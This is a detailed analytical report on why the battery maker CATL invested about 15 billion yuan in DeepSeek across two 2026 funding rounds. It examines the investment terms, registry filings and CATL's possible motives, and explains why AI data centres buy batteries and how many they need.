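# Why the battery maker CATL became a leading investor in DeepSeek in 2026

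## CATL, DeepSeek and the two funding rounds of 2026

Contemporary Amperex Technology (CATL) is a Chinese company and the world's largest battery maker. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of artificial intelligence (AI) models. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first funding round with outside investors, worth about 50 billion yuan (7.4 billion dollars), of which CATL provided about 5 billion. A second round of about 105 billion yuan followed in the autumn. CATL, its chairman and funds linked to the company reportedly provided 10 billion yuan of that, as much as the internet company Tencent and more than any other investor.

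Battery makers do not usually buy stakes in AI developers, and 15 billion yuan is a large sum even for CATL, equal to roughly a quarter of its energy storage revenue in 2025.

### CATL

Zeng Yuqun founded CATL in 2011 in Ningde, a port city in Fujian province, and is still its chairman. The company mainly sells batteries to electric car makers. It supplies more than a third of the world's vehicle batteries, measured by capacity, and has led that market since 2017.

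Its storage business is younger. An energy storage system is a large battery installation that takes in electricity and releases it later. Solar farm owners use these systems to sell midday power in the evening, and grid companies use them to steady supply. CATL's storage revenue grew about 330-fold, from 189 million yuan in 2018 to 62.4 billion in 2025. Storage brought in another 53.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 85 percent of the 2025 total. Vehicle batteries were still a much larger business in 2025, but storage has been growing fastest. It is also part of what CATL sells to AI data centres, the buildings full of chips that train or run AI models.

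Press reports use the name "CATL" loosely. The listed company has subsidiaries and affiliated funds (together, the CATL group), and more than one of them invested in DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund. High-Flyer trades using statistical models, so it already had programmers and a stock of chips. DeepSeek became widely known around the start of 2025 with its R1 model and released its V4 models in 2026, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). These models are open-weight, so anyone may download and run them. Cheng's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that most of DeepSeek's revenue comes from businesses and developers who pay to use the models through its programming interface.

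That revenue is small beside the sums investors have paid. DeepSeek took in 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026 and lost 715 million, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. In September Liang told investors that sales were running at a billion dollars a year. Since 475 million yuan is about 70 million dollars, both figures can be right only if sales rose very steeply. The billion projects a recent pace over a full year, and DeepSeek has not yet earned close to that much in any twelve months.

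For its first three years, DeepSeek took no outside money. High-Flyer paid for its research and computing, and Liang said in a 2024 interview that he had no short-term plans to raise funds. According to 虎嗅网, he changed his mind because DeepSeek was losing staff. The technical report on V4, released in late April 2026, listed nearly 300 authors and marked ten as having left. A core author of DeepSeek's first large model had gone to Tencent. Guo Daya, a central researcher on R1, left in March and reportedly joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

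A funding round could help DeepSeek keep its staff by setting a price for its shares. Employees held stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. But no outsider had ever bought a DeepSeek share, so nobody could say what the options were worth, and larger companies were offering cash. During the first round, DeepSeek also created a new option pool equal to 5 percent of the company, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at that round's price. Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was the one interest on which the company could not compromise.

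A small round would have been enough to set a price, however. The size of the actual rounds has more to do with computing. DeepSeek had begun building its own server rooms and was planning a very large data centre, which High-Flyer could not easily finance alone. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) puts computing infrastructure first among the uses of the money, ahead of hiring and model development.

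### The first round

Investors began discussing a DeepSeek round in April 2026, when the market valued the company at around 20 billion dollars. On 22 May The Information, an American technology publication, cited two people with direct knowledge in reporting that CATL planned to take part. It added that CATL was pushing hard to sell power equipment to AI data centres. On 3 June Reuters published a fuller list of investors, also from unnamed sources. TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion from Tencent, CATL* (2026) relayed the list: 20 billion yuan from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from CATL, with the e-commerce company JD.com, the games company NetEase and a state AI fund in the last stages of talks.

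The round closed on June 15 or 16, depending on the account, and the reported amounts matched the Reuters list. JD.com, NetEase and the investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith each invested about 3 billion yuan. Two smaller investment firms invested about 1.5 billion each, and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund about 1 billion. The reported amounts add up to 51 billion yuan. Two fifths of that was Liang's own money. Outside investors supplied the other 31 billion or so, roughly a sixth of which came from CATL. All of them except the state fund invested through a limited partnership that Liang controls, and they received no votes.

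Liang also chose DeepSeek's investors. According to 虎嗅网, he invited most of the institutions, and one state-backed fund that offered 3 billion yuan through an intermediary was given a company email address and then heard nothing. CATL therefore got its stake both because it wanted one and because Liang was willing to accept its money while turning other investors away.

### The second round

DeepSeek was raising money again four weeks later. A 14 July report on The Information's *Deepseek* topic page put the target for a second round at 50 billion yuan. On 25 July, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company had told prospective investors of a pause. Talks resumed, and on 6 October Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan, with Tencent and CATL among the largest investors.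 The total could approach 100 billion yuan based on signed term sheets, according to TechNode's summary of the report, *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026).

By 22 October the figure was about 100 billion yuan. Bloomberg reported that day that the round was complete, while Reuters reported that it would close within days. 智东西's *DeepSeek千亿融资名单曝光* (2026) summarises a 30 October report by The Information, which gave a final total of 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, including 10 billion from Tencent and 10 billion from CATL and its chairman.

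Bloomberg's sources attributed the doubling of the fundraising target to investor demand. The Information's sources said DeepSeek needed more money because prices for Nvidia's best chips kept rising and it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. Both accounts could easily be true, since strong demand would have let DeepSeek raise the extra money it wanted.

The table shows how much the main investors put into each round, in billions of yuan. The second-round amounts for NetEase, China Mobile and CITIC Securities are calculated from their registered shares of the investment partnership, assuming a partnership total of 104.5 billion.

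| Investor | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | none reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL group (second round: with Zeng Yuqun) | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com | 3 | not on the list |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| China Mobile | – | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | – | 8 |

The phone maker vivo, the appliance maker Midea, the delivery company Meituan, the car maker Geely and a fund linked to the chip manufacturer SMIC appear further down the second-round list. State investors supplied about 27 percent of the money, compared with 2 percent in June. CATL was an early and unusual industrial backer in the first round and one of many in the second, though it was still by far the largest backer among the manufacturers.

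Liang was partly responsible for this mix. He preferred large institutions that could help DeepSeek with suppliers or customers, according to *报道：DeepSeek完成1000亿元融资 宁德时代和腾讯参投* (鲍). DeepSeek also vetted the investors behind the participating funds and turned at least one away. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), citing people close to the deal, reported that some who asked for better terms found they could not negotiate.

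### What the filings confirm

Nearly all the amounts so far come from unnamed people talking to reporters, but readers can check some of them against public filings. Chinese companies must register their shareholders and their registered capital, and commercial data services republish the entries. The entries list shareholders' names and percentage stakes, but not the price anyone paid.

东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) cites July registry entries showing that the first-round investors' partnership held about 8.52 percent of DeepSeek. Wending Investment, a wholly owned subsidiary of CATL, held about 11.7 percent of the partnership, and Puquan Capital, an affiliated investment firm, held about 5 percent. Their combined 16.7 percent of the partnership amounted to about 1.4 percent of DeepSeek.

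Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, had to file a disclosure because its subsidiary had invested in DeepSeek indirectly through a fund. The disclosure put DeepSeek's post-money valuation, meaning its value including the new money, at more than 350 billion yuan, as Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported. At that valuation, CATL's 1.4 percent stake is worth about 5 billion yuan, the figure the unnamed sources gave. If CATL's two vehicles paid the same price as everyone else, 3.5 billion of it came from the subsidiary and 1.5 billion from the affiliate. Some Chinese reports gave 350 billion as the value before the new money, and others gave about 330 billion after it, but the registered percentages fit Korrun's version better than either.

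By 19 November DeepSeek had registered a new shareholder, a second partnership with 31 new partners, and 东方财富网's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) reported that the second round had closed. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郭, 2026) puts the partnership's stake in DeepSeek at 17.265 percent. According to the registry, three funds connected with CATL hold 4.9198, 4.4410 and 0.2045 percent of the partnership. Their total, 9.5653 percent, equals Tencent's share to the fourth decimal place.

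The size of that equal part in yuan is less certain. The registration gives no amount and DeepSeek has disclosed none, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* noted on 20 November, so the 10 billion yuan remains a reported figure. It is credible because it fits the other reported amounts. The Information put the total raised at 105.5 billion, including 1 billion reported for the national AI fund, which is not among the partners. If the partnership raised the remaining 104.5 billion, a 9.5653 percent share comes to 10 billion.

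DeepSeek's reported post-money valuation is 615.5 billion yuan, but registry figures suggest slightly less. Its registered capital rose from 16.45 million to 19.92 million yuan, so new shares make up 17.4 percent of the company. If investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for all of them at one price, the whole company was worth about 605 billion. Adding the new money to the reported pre-money valuation of 500 billion gives the same total. On either figure, DeepSeek's value had risen by more than two thirds since June, and about 100 billion yuan of the increase was new cash.

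CATL's second purchase amounts to about 1.65 percent of DeepSeek. The new shares diluted its first stake from 1.4 to about 1.2 percent, so the group's funds and subsidiaries together hold a little under 3 percent.

The Information attributed the 10 billion invested in the second round to CATL and Zeng Yuqun jointly, and 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) repeats that description. Neither account divides the sum between the listed company and Zeng himself. The split bears on motive, because battery orders would be a reason for CATL to invest but a much weaker one for Zeng to invest his private fortune, except through the shares he owns in CATL.

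### Five explanations

According to 杨, people involved in the second round described several motives among its investors, none of them specific to CATL. Most industrial companies cared about working with DeepSeek on technology and applications, funds looked at the price and likely return, and many investors also wanted to support Chinese models.

There are five possible explanations for CATL's investment in DeepSeek. The most common, which Sun (2026) gave when the first round closed, is that the stake might bring orders for storage and power equipment, which CATL makes and AI data centres need. CATL might instead have wanted closer access to DeepSeek's models and engineers for its own research and factories. It might have been seeking favour with Beijing by backing a company whose success the Chinese government wants. It might have bought the stake as a financial investment, expecting to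 sell at a profit after DeepSeek lists on the stock exchange. Or it might have wanted to lift its own share price, which could rise if investors came to see CATL as an AI company.

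## What CATL's stake entitles it to, and what CATL has said

CATL invested in DeepSeek through a limited partnership, which holds the shares. CATL itself owns none. In this type of fund, the limited partners supply the money and the general partner makes every decision. Liang controls the general partner.

### The terms of the June round

The Information reported the terms on 15 June, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal, and TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) summarises that report. Each outside investor paid into the partnership, which then bought a stake in DeepSeek. Because the partnership is the shareholder, its general partner casts all the votes that come with the stake. The investors get only their portion of the partnership's earnings. They also accepted a five-year lock-up, so CATL cannot sell its June 2026 investment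 until mid-2031.

In return, investors can see financial information that DeepSeek does not publish, and they have priority if DeepSeek raises money again. Both rights are common in venture capital.

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund got better terms than CATL, though it paid only a fifth as much. It bought its shares directly, has voting rights and may sell at any time. Its stake after the round was only 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, too small for its votes to decide anything, but Liang was evidently able to offer better terms than CATL's.

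### Which terms the public record confirms

Reuters could not verify The Information's report when it appeared. Neither DeepSeek nor the investors had confirmed it, according to NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026).

The company registry has since confirmed the basic structure. 东方财富网 found two new DeepSeek shareholders in the July entries: the state fund and Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership that holds the other outside investors' money. Liang owns 99 percent of Chengli's general partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce. CATL's lack of votes follows almost automatically, since it is not a DeepSeek shareholder itself and does not manage the partnership that holds its money.

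The lock-up and the rights to information and priority are harder to check, because such terms are normally set out in private agreements. The priority right has some support. A person close to the second round told 杨 that first-round investors could claim their allocations before others, and at least four investment firms did invest again, as did Tencent and CATL.

The information right may be less useful than it sounds. 杨 also reported that participants in the second round received little material about DeepSeek. DeepSeek may show its accounts only to existing investors, or it may show little to anyone. If CATL does see the accounts, it can probably tell how much DeepSeek is spending on data centres, which would be useful because CATL wants to sell equipment for them.

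CATL may hope to sell power equipment to DeepSeek, but there is no evidence that its stake gives it a contractual claim to such orders. 电动知家, a Chinese electric-vehicle news account, wrote in July that the stake gives CATL priority in supplying DeepSeek with energy storage and high-voltage direct current equipment, which feeds power to servers with fewer conversion steps than the usual backup systems. It named no source, and The Information's account of the terms includes no supply rights.

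### Korrun's filings as a check

The best documentary evidence on the first round comes from the luggage maker Korrun (开润股份). Its *关于全资子公司与专业投资机构共同投资的公告* (2026) announced that a Korrun subsidiary had agreed on 29 May to put 40 million yuan into a fund run by Monolith. According to Reuters, a later filing disclosed that this fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. At that price, DeepSeek was worth 350.88 billion yuan.

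According to the registry, Monolith holds about 9.7 percent of Chengli, and Chengli held 8.52 percent of DeepSeek. Multiplying the two gives 0.826 percent, almost exactly the figure in Korrun's filing. Monolith therefore seems to hold its entire stake through Liang's partnership, as The Information's sources had described.

A second listed company, Jiuan Medical, disclosed that it paid 750 million yuan through another fund for about 0.21 percent of DeepSeek. That implies a valuation of about 357 billion yuan, and rounding in the percentage can explain the difference.

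Reuters says the filings do not specify whether the funds bought new or existing shares, or whether the shares carry different rights. It therefore treats 350.88 billion as the valuation implied by one transaction, which may differ from the round's official valuation.

CATL appears to have invested at the same valuation as Monolith, which paid 2.9 billion yuan for 9.7 percent of the partnership. At that valuation, the CATL group's 16.7 percent would cost 4.99 billion, which matches the reported 5 billion.

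CATL paid no visible premium for its stake, which has some bearing on its motives. If it had also been buying orders or political goodwill, it might have been willing to pay more than an investment firm that wanted only a return. The lack of a premium does not rule out such benefits, but CATL did not have to pay extra for them in the share price.

Korrun's filings neither confirm nor rule out a five-year lock-up. After its share price jumped in mid-July, Korrun had to publish a further notice, 开润股份's *关于股票交易异常波动的公告* (2026), in which it warned that exiting the investment could take longer than planned and that there might be fewer ways to exit. These warnings would fit such a lock-up, but they are also standard for an investment in a private company, and the notice does not mention a fixed period.

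### Whether the October round repeats the terms

The second round kept investors' money separate from votes, as 郭 reports. According to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), Liang's company Chengce is the general partner of both the first partnership and the new one, Hangzhou Chengyan. When the 31 investors joined, Chengce's share of the new partnership fell from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent. This did not weaken Liang's control, because a general partner's authority does not depend on how much it has invested.

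Liang kept this structure even though, 杨 reports, one state-owned investor stayed out because of it. China Mobile and China Telecom, which are also state-owned, accepted it.

The national AI fund was probably exempt again. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan in the second round. Chengyan's shares account for 3,438,974 yuan of that, so someone else must have bought the remaining 32,237. At the price Chengyan's investors paid, assuming they put in 104.5 billion yuan, those shares would have cost about 980 million yuan. 郭 gives the same figure for the state fund's investment in the first round. Since the fund reportedly put in a similar amount again but is not among Chengyan's partners, it very likely bought the shares directly.

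It is unclear whether the five-year lock-up also applies to the second round. If it does, CATL cannot sell its larger purchase until late 2031.

### How much CATL owns, and through which companies

In June Reuters reported that the first round could value DeepSeek at 350 to 400 billion yuan. Five billion yuan would buy 1.43 percent of the company at the lower valuation and 1.25 percent at the higher one. The registered holdings come to 1.42 percent.

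The CATL group invested through five vehicles, two in the first round and three in the second. The table gives each vehicle's share of its partnership, its current stake in DeepSeek after dilution in the second round, and its approximate cost. First-round costs are based on the Monolith fund's price, and second-round costs on a partnership total of 104.5 billion yuan.

| Vehicle | Round | Share of partnership | Stake in DeepSeek now | Approximate cost (billion yuan) |
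|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wending Investment | First | 11.7% | 0.82% | 3.5 |
| Puquan Capital (CATL Capital) | First | 5% | 0.35% | 1.5 |
| Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan | Second | 4.9198% | 0.85% | 5.1 |
| Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan | Second | 4.4410% | 0.77% | 4.6 |
| Fujian Shidai Zeyuan | Second | 0.2045% | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 2.83% | 15.0 |

Only one of the five, Wending, is a wholly owned subsidiary of the listed company. Yicai Global describes the three second-round vehicles as investment funds backed by CATL. Funds usually pool money from several investors, and the registered shares do not show whose money these three invested.

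Zeng may have put his own money into the first round as well as the second, since The Information named CATL and its chairman together as investors in both, according to 智东西. If so, the money probably went through Puquan, because CATL owns all of Wending. CATL's shareholders can therefore be sure of owning only Wending's 0.82 percent, plus whatever share CATL has in the funds. CATL itself can have spent at most the often-quoted 15 billion yuan.

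The second purchase was also much larger than CATL needed to avoid dilution. Keeping its stake at 1.42 percent would have cost about 1.5 billion yuan, and the group spent more than six times as much. The price was much higher than in the first purchase. By then the group's members had been investors for about four months and may have seen DeepSeek's accounts.

### Why control cannot be the motive

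CATL cannot have expected a say in how DeepSeek is run. It has no votes, and votes on less than 3 percent of the shares would have changed little anyway. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, cites an estimate that Liang still holds about 67.4 percent of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, after the second round. Under Chinese company law, the most important decisions, such as changing a company's charter or merging it with another, need two thirds of the votes. If the estimate is right, Liang can pass these alone. He also votes the shares that the two partnerships hold for outside investors, about 24 percent of the company.

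The CATL group can buy influence over a company for less than it spent on DeepSeek. In May 2026, funds affiliated with CATL agreed to pay about 6.4 billion yuan for up to 38.1 percent of VNET, a data-centre operator, which would make them its largest shareholder. The group has spent more than twice as much on DeepSeek for a percentage stake less than a tenth as large.

CATL could still have informal influence. Liang may well listen to a company that has helped to raise 15 billion yuan for him, especially on subjects it knows well, such as power supply. But he does not have to, and CATL cannot make DeepSeek buy its batteries or share research with it.

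### What CATL has said

CATL's public statements about AI are mostly about electricity. In a November 2024 interview, Zeng said the company planned to build independent energy systems that could power very large data centres or even whole cities. On its April 2026 results call, the company described energy as the bottleneck of computing.

Zeng's fullest comments come from a later interview, which 钛媒体's *宁德时代投资 DeepSeek，是曾毓群的一场 AI 阳谋* quoted in June 2026, a week before the first round closed. He said that when CATL considers entering a business, it looks for a large market, a high technical barrier and a chance to reuse its existing skills, and that it stays out of many businesses. He also said that CATL treats AI as a tool and does not intend to compete with AI companies. But AI runs on energy, he said, and a token (the short unit of text that AI models process and generate, and that developers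 charge for) is ultimately energy, so CATL hoped to help supply energy to AI data centres.

This is imprecise as physics, but the business argument is clear enough. Every token a model produces uses electricity, so more use of AI means more demand for power and for the equipment that delivers it. CATL can profit from that growth without building a model.

However, this argument does not explain why CATL needed a stake in a model developer. A company can sell batteries to data centres without owning part of their customers, as most suppliers do. If AI as a whole uses more electricity, CATL gains whichever developer wins. Zeng's remarks would explain the DeepSeek investment only if something else were also true, for example that shareholders get orders other suppliers do not. He did not say that in the remarks 钛媒体 quotes.

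His description of AI as a tool fits about as well with another explanation, that CATL wants to use AI in its laboratories and factories and may have invested to be close to a leading developer. His promise not to compete with AI companies is consistent with CATL's acceptance of a small stake with no votes. The promise also makes it unlikely that CATL saw DeepSeek as a first step towards developing its own general AI models.

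CATL does not appear to have explained publicly why it invested in DeepSeek, so every specific motive attributed to it is an inference from its business, the terms it accepted and the timing of its purchases. It may not have had to explain, since the disclosure rules for listed companies depend partly on the size of a deal relative to the company, and CATL is very large. Korrun, which invested 40 million yuan, told its shareholders that its investment was purely financial.

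CATL's silence is also weak evidence against the less flattering explanations. Zeng has come close to saying that the company wants orders, which is easy to admit. But few chairmen would announce that they had bought a stake to please the government or to lift their own share price, even if they had.

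## Why AI data centres buy batteries, and how many

The most common explanation for CATL's investment starts with how much electricity AI uses. 象先志's *宁德时代为何挤进了DeepSeek的大名单* (2026), a commentary from early June, argued that competition in AI was shifting from chips to electricity. Chinese computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6 percent of the country's electricity. *储能企业加速入局AIDC赛道* (殷, 2026) reports that the China Electricity Council, an industry association, expects them to use 800 billion in 2030, or about 6 percent.

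Batteries do not generate electricity, so a data centre that is short of power needs a power station or a grid connection. It has a reason to buy batteries only if the timing of its supply is also a problem. How much it spends on them depends on how long they must supply power on a single charge.

### What the batteries do

The batteries' fastest job takes milliseconds. A conventional server cabinet draws a steady 4 to 8 kilowatts, while a cabinet of 72 Nvidia AI chips draws 120 to 140, according to 酷玩实验室's *订单狂翻几十倍* (2026). The AI cabinet's load also jumps, because when developers train a large model, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, stop to exchange results, wait for the slowest chip and start again. The whole building's power draw therefore swings repeatedly between full and near idle.

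Power stations cannot follow changes that fast. According to *算力用电激增，曾毓群称储能已是“不可或缺的新型基础设施”* (周, 2026), the US Department of Energy warned in May 2026 that some of these swings could interfere with equipment at nearby power plants. Zeng Yuqun told a storage conference in October that a surge in demand from AI data centres had once come close to destabilising or even shutting down a grid in China. Zeng has a commercial interest in selling batteries, but he described the same mechanism.

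Batteries smooth the swings in a data centre's power demand by charging while the chips idle and discharging when they start up again. Engineers put capacitors and small batteries inside the cabinets to handle the quickest changes, and large installations outside the building to handle changes that last seconds to minutes. The equipment has to respond within about two milliseconds.

Servers stop at once if they lose power, and diesel generators take time to start, so data centres have for decades used batteries to cover the minutes in between. AI has made this backup more important, since an interrupted training run can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *出货量已超去年全年！AI基建撬动储能需求* (陆, 2026).

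Batteries can also cut the electricity bill if they last for hours. Power often costs more at busy times of day, but data centre owners do not want to switch off expensive chips to avoid peak prices. Instead, a battery charges when power is cheap and supplies the servers when prices are high. Latitude Media's *How the AI boom has impacted US battery storage so far* (2026) reports that on-site batteries at American businesses, mostly data centres, last 2.05 hours on average in 2026. Analysts expect this to rise to 3.25 hours by 2030, as data centres use batteries more to avoid peak prices.

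Data centres that run on wind and solar power need the most batteries. A solar farm produces nothing at night and a wind farm may produce little for days, but the servers run all the time. Batteries can supply power overnight but are too expensive to cover a windless week, so these data centres still need the grid or another power source.

Many American data centres have chosen gas instead. The *ESMO executive summary*, part of an American industry outlook, reported this preference early in the year. Gas turbines supply most of the power at a steady rate, and batteries handle the sudden changes, which turbines follow poorly. An analyst quoted in S&P Global's *Energy storage outlook jumps as hyperscalers, suppliers tighten ties* (2026) said this use of batteries was attracting more interest than any other on-site application. It brings battery makers business, but a battery that supports a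 turbine can be much smaller than one that has to supply the power itself after sunset.

### Direct current and the move to 800 volts

The grid delivers alternating current, but batteries and chips run on direct current. The usual backup system, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), converts the incoming power to direct current to keep its battery charged. It then converts the power back to alternating current and sends it to the servers, whose power units convert it to direct current again. Every conversion wastes some energy as heat.

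High-voltage direct current (HVDC) supply skips the conversion back to alternating current. It turns grid power into direct current at a few hundred volts, the battery connects to the same line, and the servers only have to lower the voltage. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, says HVDC is more efficient, takes up less space and costs less than a UPS. At a site that draws 100 megawatts all year, each percentage point of efficiency saves about 8.8 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth about 4.4 million yuan if power costs 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

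Chinese HVDC systems have typically run at 240 or 336 volts. AI cabinets are outgrowing those voltages because future ones may draw a megawatt each, compared with roughly 10 kilowatts for a traditional cabinet, according to ESS News' *CATL invests $600 million in Chinese data center power business*. Current equals power divided by voltage, so supplying one megawatt takes nearly 4,200 amperes at 240 volts but 1,250 at 800 volts. Heat loss rises with the square of the current, so the same cable would lose about one eleventh as much at 800 volts. Builders can use the lower current to save copper and space.

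Nvidia has proposed an 800-volt power supply with built-in energy storage. 字母榜's *梁文锋雪中送炭曾毓群* (2026) reports that the company has since published a common specification with Google, Microsoft and others. A brokerage analysis summarised in 中财网's *AIDC供电革命加速 储能升级成核心基建* (2026) forecasts batteries inside the cabinets, on the 800-volt line and in large installations outside.

The higher voltage makes data centres replace their power equipment, although it does not by itself increase the number of kilowatt-hours a site needs. The replacement creates a new opening for a company that can supply the battery and the electronics as one tested unit, which helps to explain CATL's interest in Zhongheng Electric, an HVDC maker. The market is still young. Sungrow, a Chinese competitor, is developing solid-state transformers, a compact way of turning grid power into direct current, and has said that it expects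 large overseas orders only in 2027 or 2028.

### A 100-megawatt example

Megawatts measure how fast a site uses energy, and megawatt-hours measure how much it has used. A site that draws 100 megawatts for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours, so a 100-megawatt-hour battery could run it for an hour.

CATL's results give a rough price for the batteries in this example. By 字母榜's calculation, CATL earned about 82 yuan of net profit per kilowatt-hour of batteries sold in the third quarter of 2026. Its profit of some 230 million yuan a day implies sales of about 258 million kilowatt-hours that quarter. Dividing its revenue of 165.2 billion yuan by those sales gives 640 yuan per kilowatt-hour. This is probably too high for storage batteries, because the revenue also includes vehicle batteries and CATL's other business.

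A second estimate uses only CATL's storage business. *宁王的资本局，神似英伟达* (刘, 2026) puts CATL's share of the world storage market at 30.4 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, manufacturers shipped 461.3 million kilowatt-hours of storage batteries worldwide. If CATL kept the same share in that period, its storage revenue was about 380 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The example uses 500 yuan (about 74 dollars), roughly midway between the two estimates. Rising lithium prices could make new contracts more expensive.

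The other assumptions are that the site draws 100 megawatts at full load, including cooling; that its generators take over within 10 minutes of a power failure; that the chips' load swings by 30 megawatts either side of the average; and that the batteries that absorb these swings can discharge fully in 15 minutes.

| Use | What the battery has to do | Storage (megawatt-hours) | Revenue (million yuan) |
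|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing sudden swings | Deliver 30 megawatts at once | 7.5 | 4 |
| Backup | Run the site for 10 minutes | 17 | 8 |
| Shifting to cheap hours | Run the site for 2 hours | 200 | 100 |
| Steadying wind and solar | Run the site for 4 hours | 400 | 200 |

Smoothing uses very little energy because each swing lasts only seconds. The battery needs 7.5 megawatt-hours of capacity only because a smaller one could not deliver 30 megawatts.

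One battery can do several jobs, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. A site that uses batteries only for smoothing and backup needs at most 25 megawatt-hours, worth about 12 million yuan. A site that also balances its own wind and solar power needs at least 16 times as much. Demand from AI data centres therefore depends more on how many need hours of storage than on how many are built. In one real case, the system that CATL helped to build for the AI company SenseTime's computing centre in Shanghai holds about 36 megawatt-hours, near the bottom of this range.

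A site could also need more than four hours of storage. Suppose it got 80 percent of its power from solar panels alone. It uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, so the panels would have to provide 1,920. Running the site directly for eight hours would use 800 of those, and batteries would have to supply the other 1,120 after dark. Those batteries would cost 560 million yuan. Few developers would do this where they could mix solar with wind and grid power.

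A data centre can recover the price of a battery by charging it when power is cheap and using it when power is expensive. If peak power costs 0.5 yuan more per kilowatt-hour than off-peak power, a 200-megawatt-hour battery that charges and discharges once a day saves up to 36.5 million yuan a year. It would earn back its 100-million-yuan price in about three years, or somewhat longer after installation costs and energy losses. With half the price gap it would take twice as long, so demand for batteries for this purpose depends heavily on local tariffs.

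Batteries also cost little compared with the rest of a data centre. 殷 cites a CITIC Securities forecast that China will add 78.5 gigawatts of data centres in its 2026–2030 plan period at a cost of 10.7 trillion yuan. That comes to about 13.6 billion yuan per 100 megawatts, to which even the 400-megawatt-hour battery would add only 1.5 percent. This fits what Sungrow's vice-chairman told 陆, that data-centre customers care less about price than about quality and delivery, and that margins are better than in ordinary storage.

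However, a battery for one site is a small order for CATL. At a profit of 82 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the 400-megawatt-hour battery would earn it about 33 million yuan. The company would need more than 300 such orders to match its 2025 storage revenue.

### Scarce grid connections in the United States

American developers buy batteries mostly because they cannot connect to the grid quickly. 酷玩实验室 reports that they wait three to seven years in some areas. In PJM, the grid region with the densest cluster of data centres, the price that power stations receive for being available rose more than 11-fold between the 2024/25 and 2026/27 delivery years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company had chips it could not install because it lacked power and ready buildings.

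Amazon, Meta and xAI are responding by building their own power supply on site, combining gas turbines and generators with batteries, according to Latitude Media. xAI used two large Tesla battery installations at its Colossus site while it waited for a grid connection. SEIA's *Energy Storage Market Outlook Q3 2026* (2026) reports that in June federal regulators ordered all six regional grid operators under their authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting very large customers. Faster connections would remove one reason to buy batteries, although operators might favour customers who can use storage to cut their demand at peak times.

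US tariffs and tax rules limit how far CATL can exploit this shortage. In January 2026 the United States raised one of its tariffs on Chinese storage batteries from 7.5 to 25 percent, and other duties apply on top of it. Projects can also lose tax credits if too little of their equipment is American. Even so, an analyst told S&P Global that the large technology companies might give up a tax credit to save time, because Chinese manufacturers can deliver good batteries quickly and fairly cheaply.

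Chinese data centres face less of a power shortage. The China Electricity Council's percentages imply that the country will use about 2,700 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2025. Data centres account for less than a quarter of that increase. China is expanding its power system mainly for other users, so it has more room for data centres. But data-centre growth is concentrated in a few places, so local lines can run short of capacity even when the country as a whole has plenty of power. As of June 2026, Goldman Sachs counted 12.5 gigawatts of running and planned data centres in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia.

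This difference matters for CATL's stake in DeepSeek because DeepSeek is building its own data centre in China. American buyers will pay for batteries to open years earlier. Batteries usually save less time in China, so buyers there need another reason, and government policy provides one.

### Chinese rules on green power

Four Chinese government departments set a target for new data centres at the national computing hubs to get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025, 字母榜 reports. The hubs are eight regions where the government wants to concentrate data centres. According to China's energy regulator, their electricity use has grown an average of 39.5 percent a year over the past three years, so the target covers much of the growth.

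In principle, a data centre can meet a green-power target without batteries by buying wind and solar power through the grid and leaving the grid company to balance supply and demand. Batteries are easier to justify under a newer arrangement called green direct connection, in which a wind or solar farm supplies a particular customer over a dedicated line. Developers have to plan the generation, the line and the customer's demand together. The customer then has to handle much of the variation in its supply, which makes the hours-long batteries in the sizing example useful.

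Direct connection is part of a broader policy, computing-electricity coordination, under which China plans data centres together with power generation, storage and grid supply. The government's annual work report included the policy among new infrastructure projects for the first time in 2026, according to 陆. CITIC Securities expects investment in computing-electricity coordination, which covers more than batteries, to total about 2 trillion yuan over the five-year plan period and grow by about 42 percent a year.

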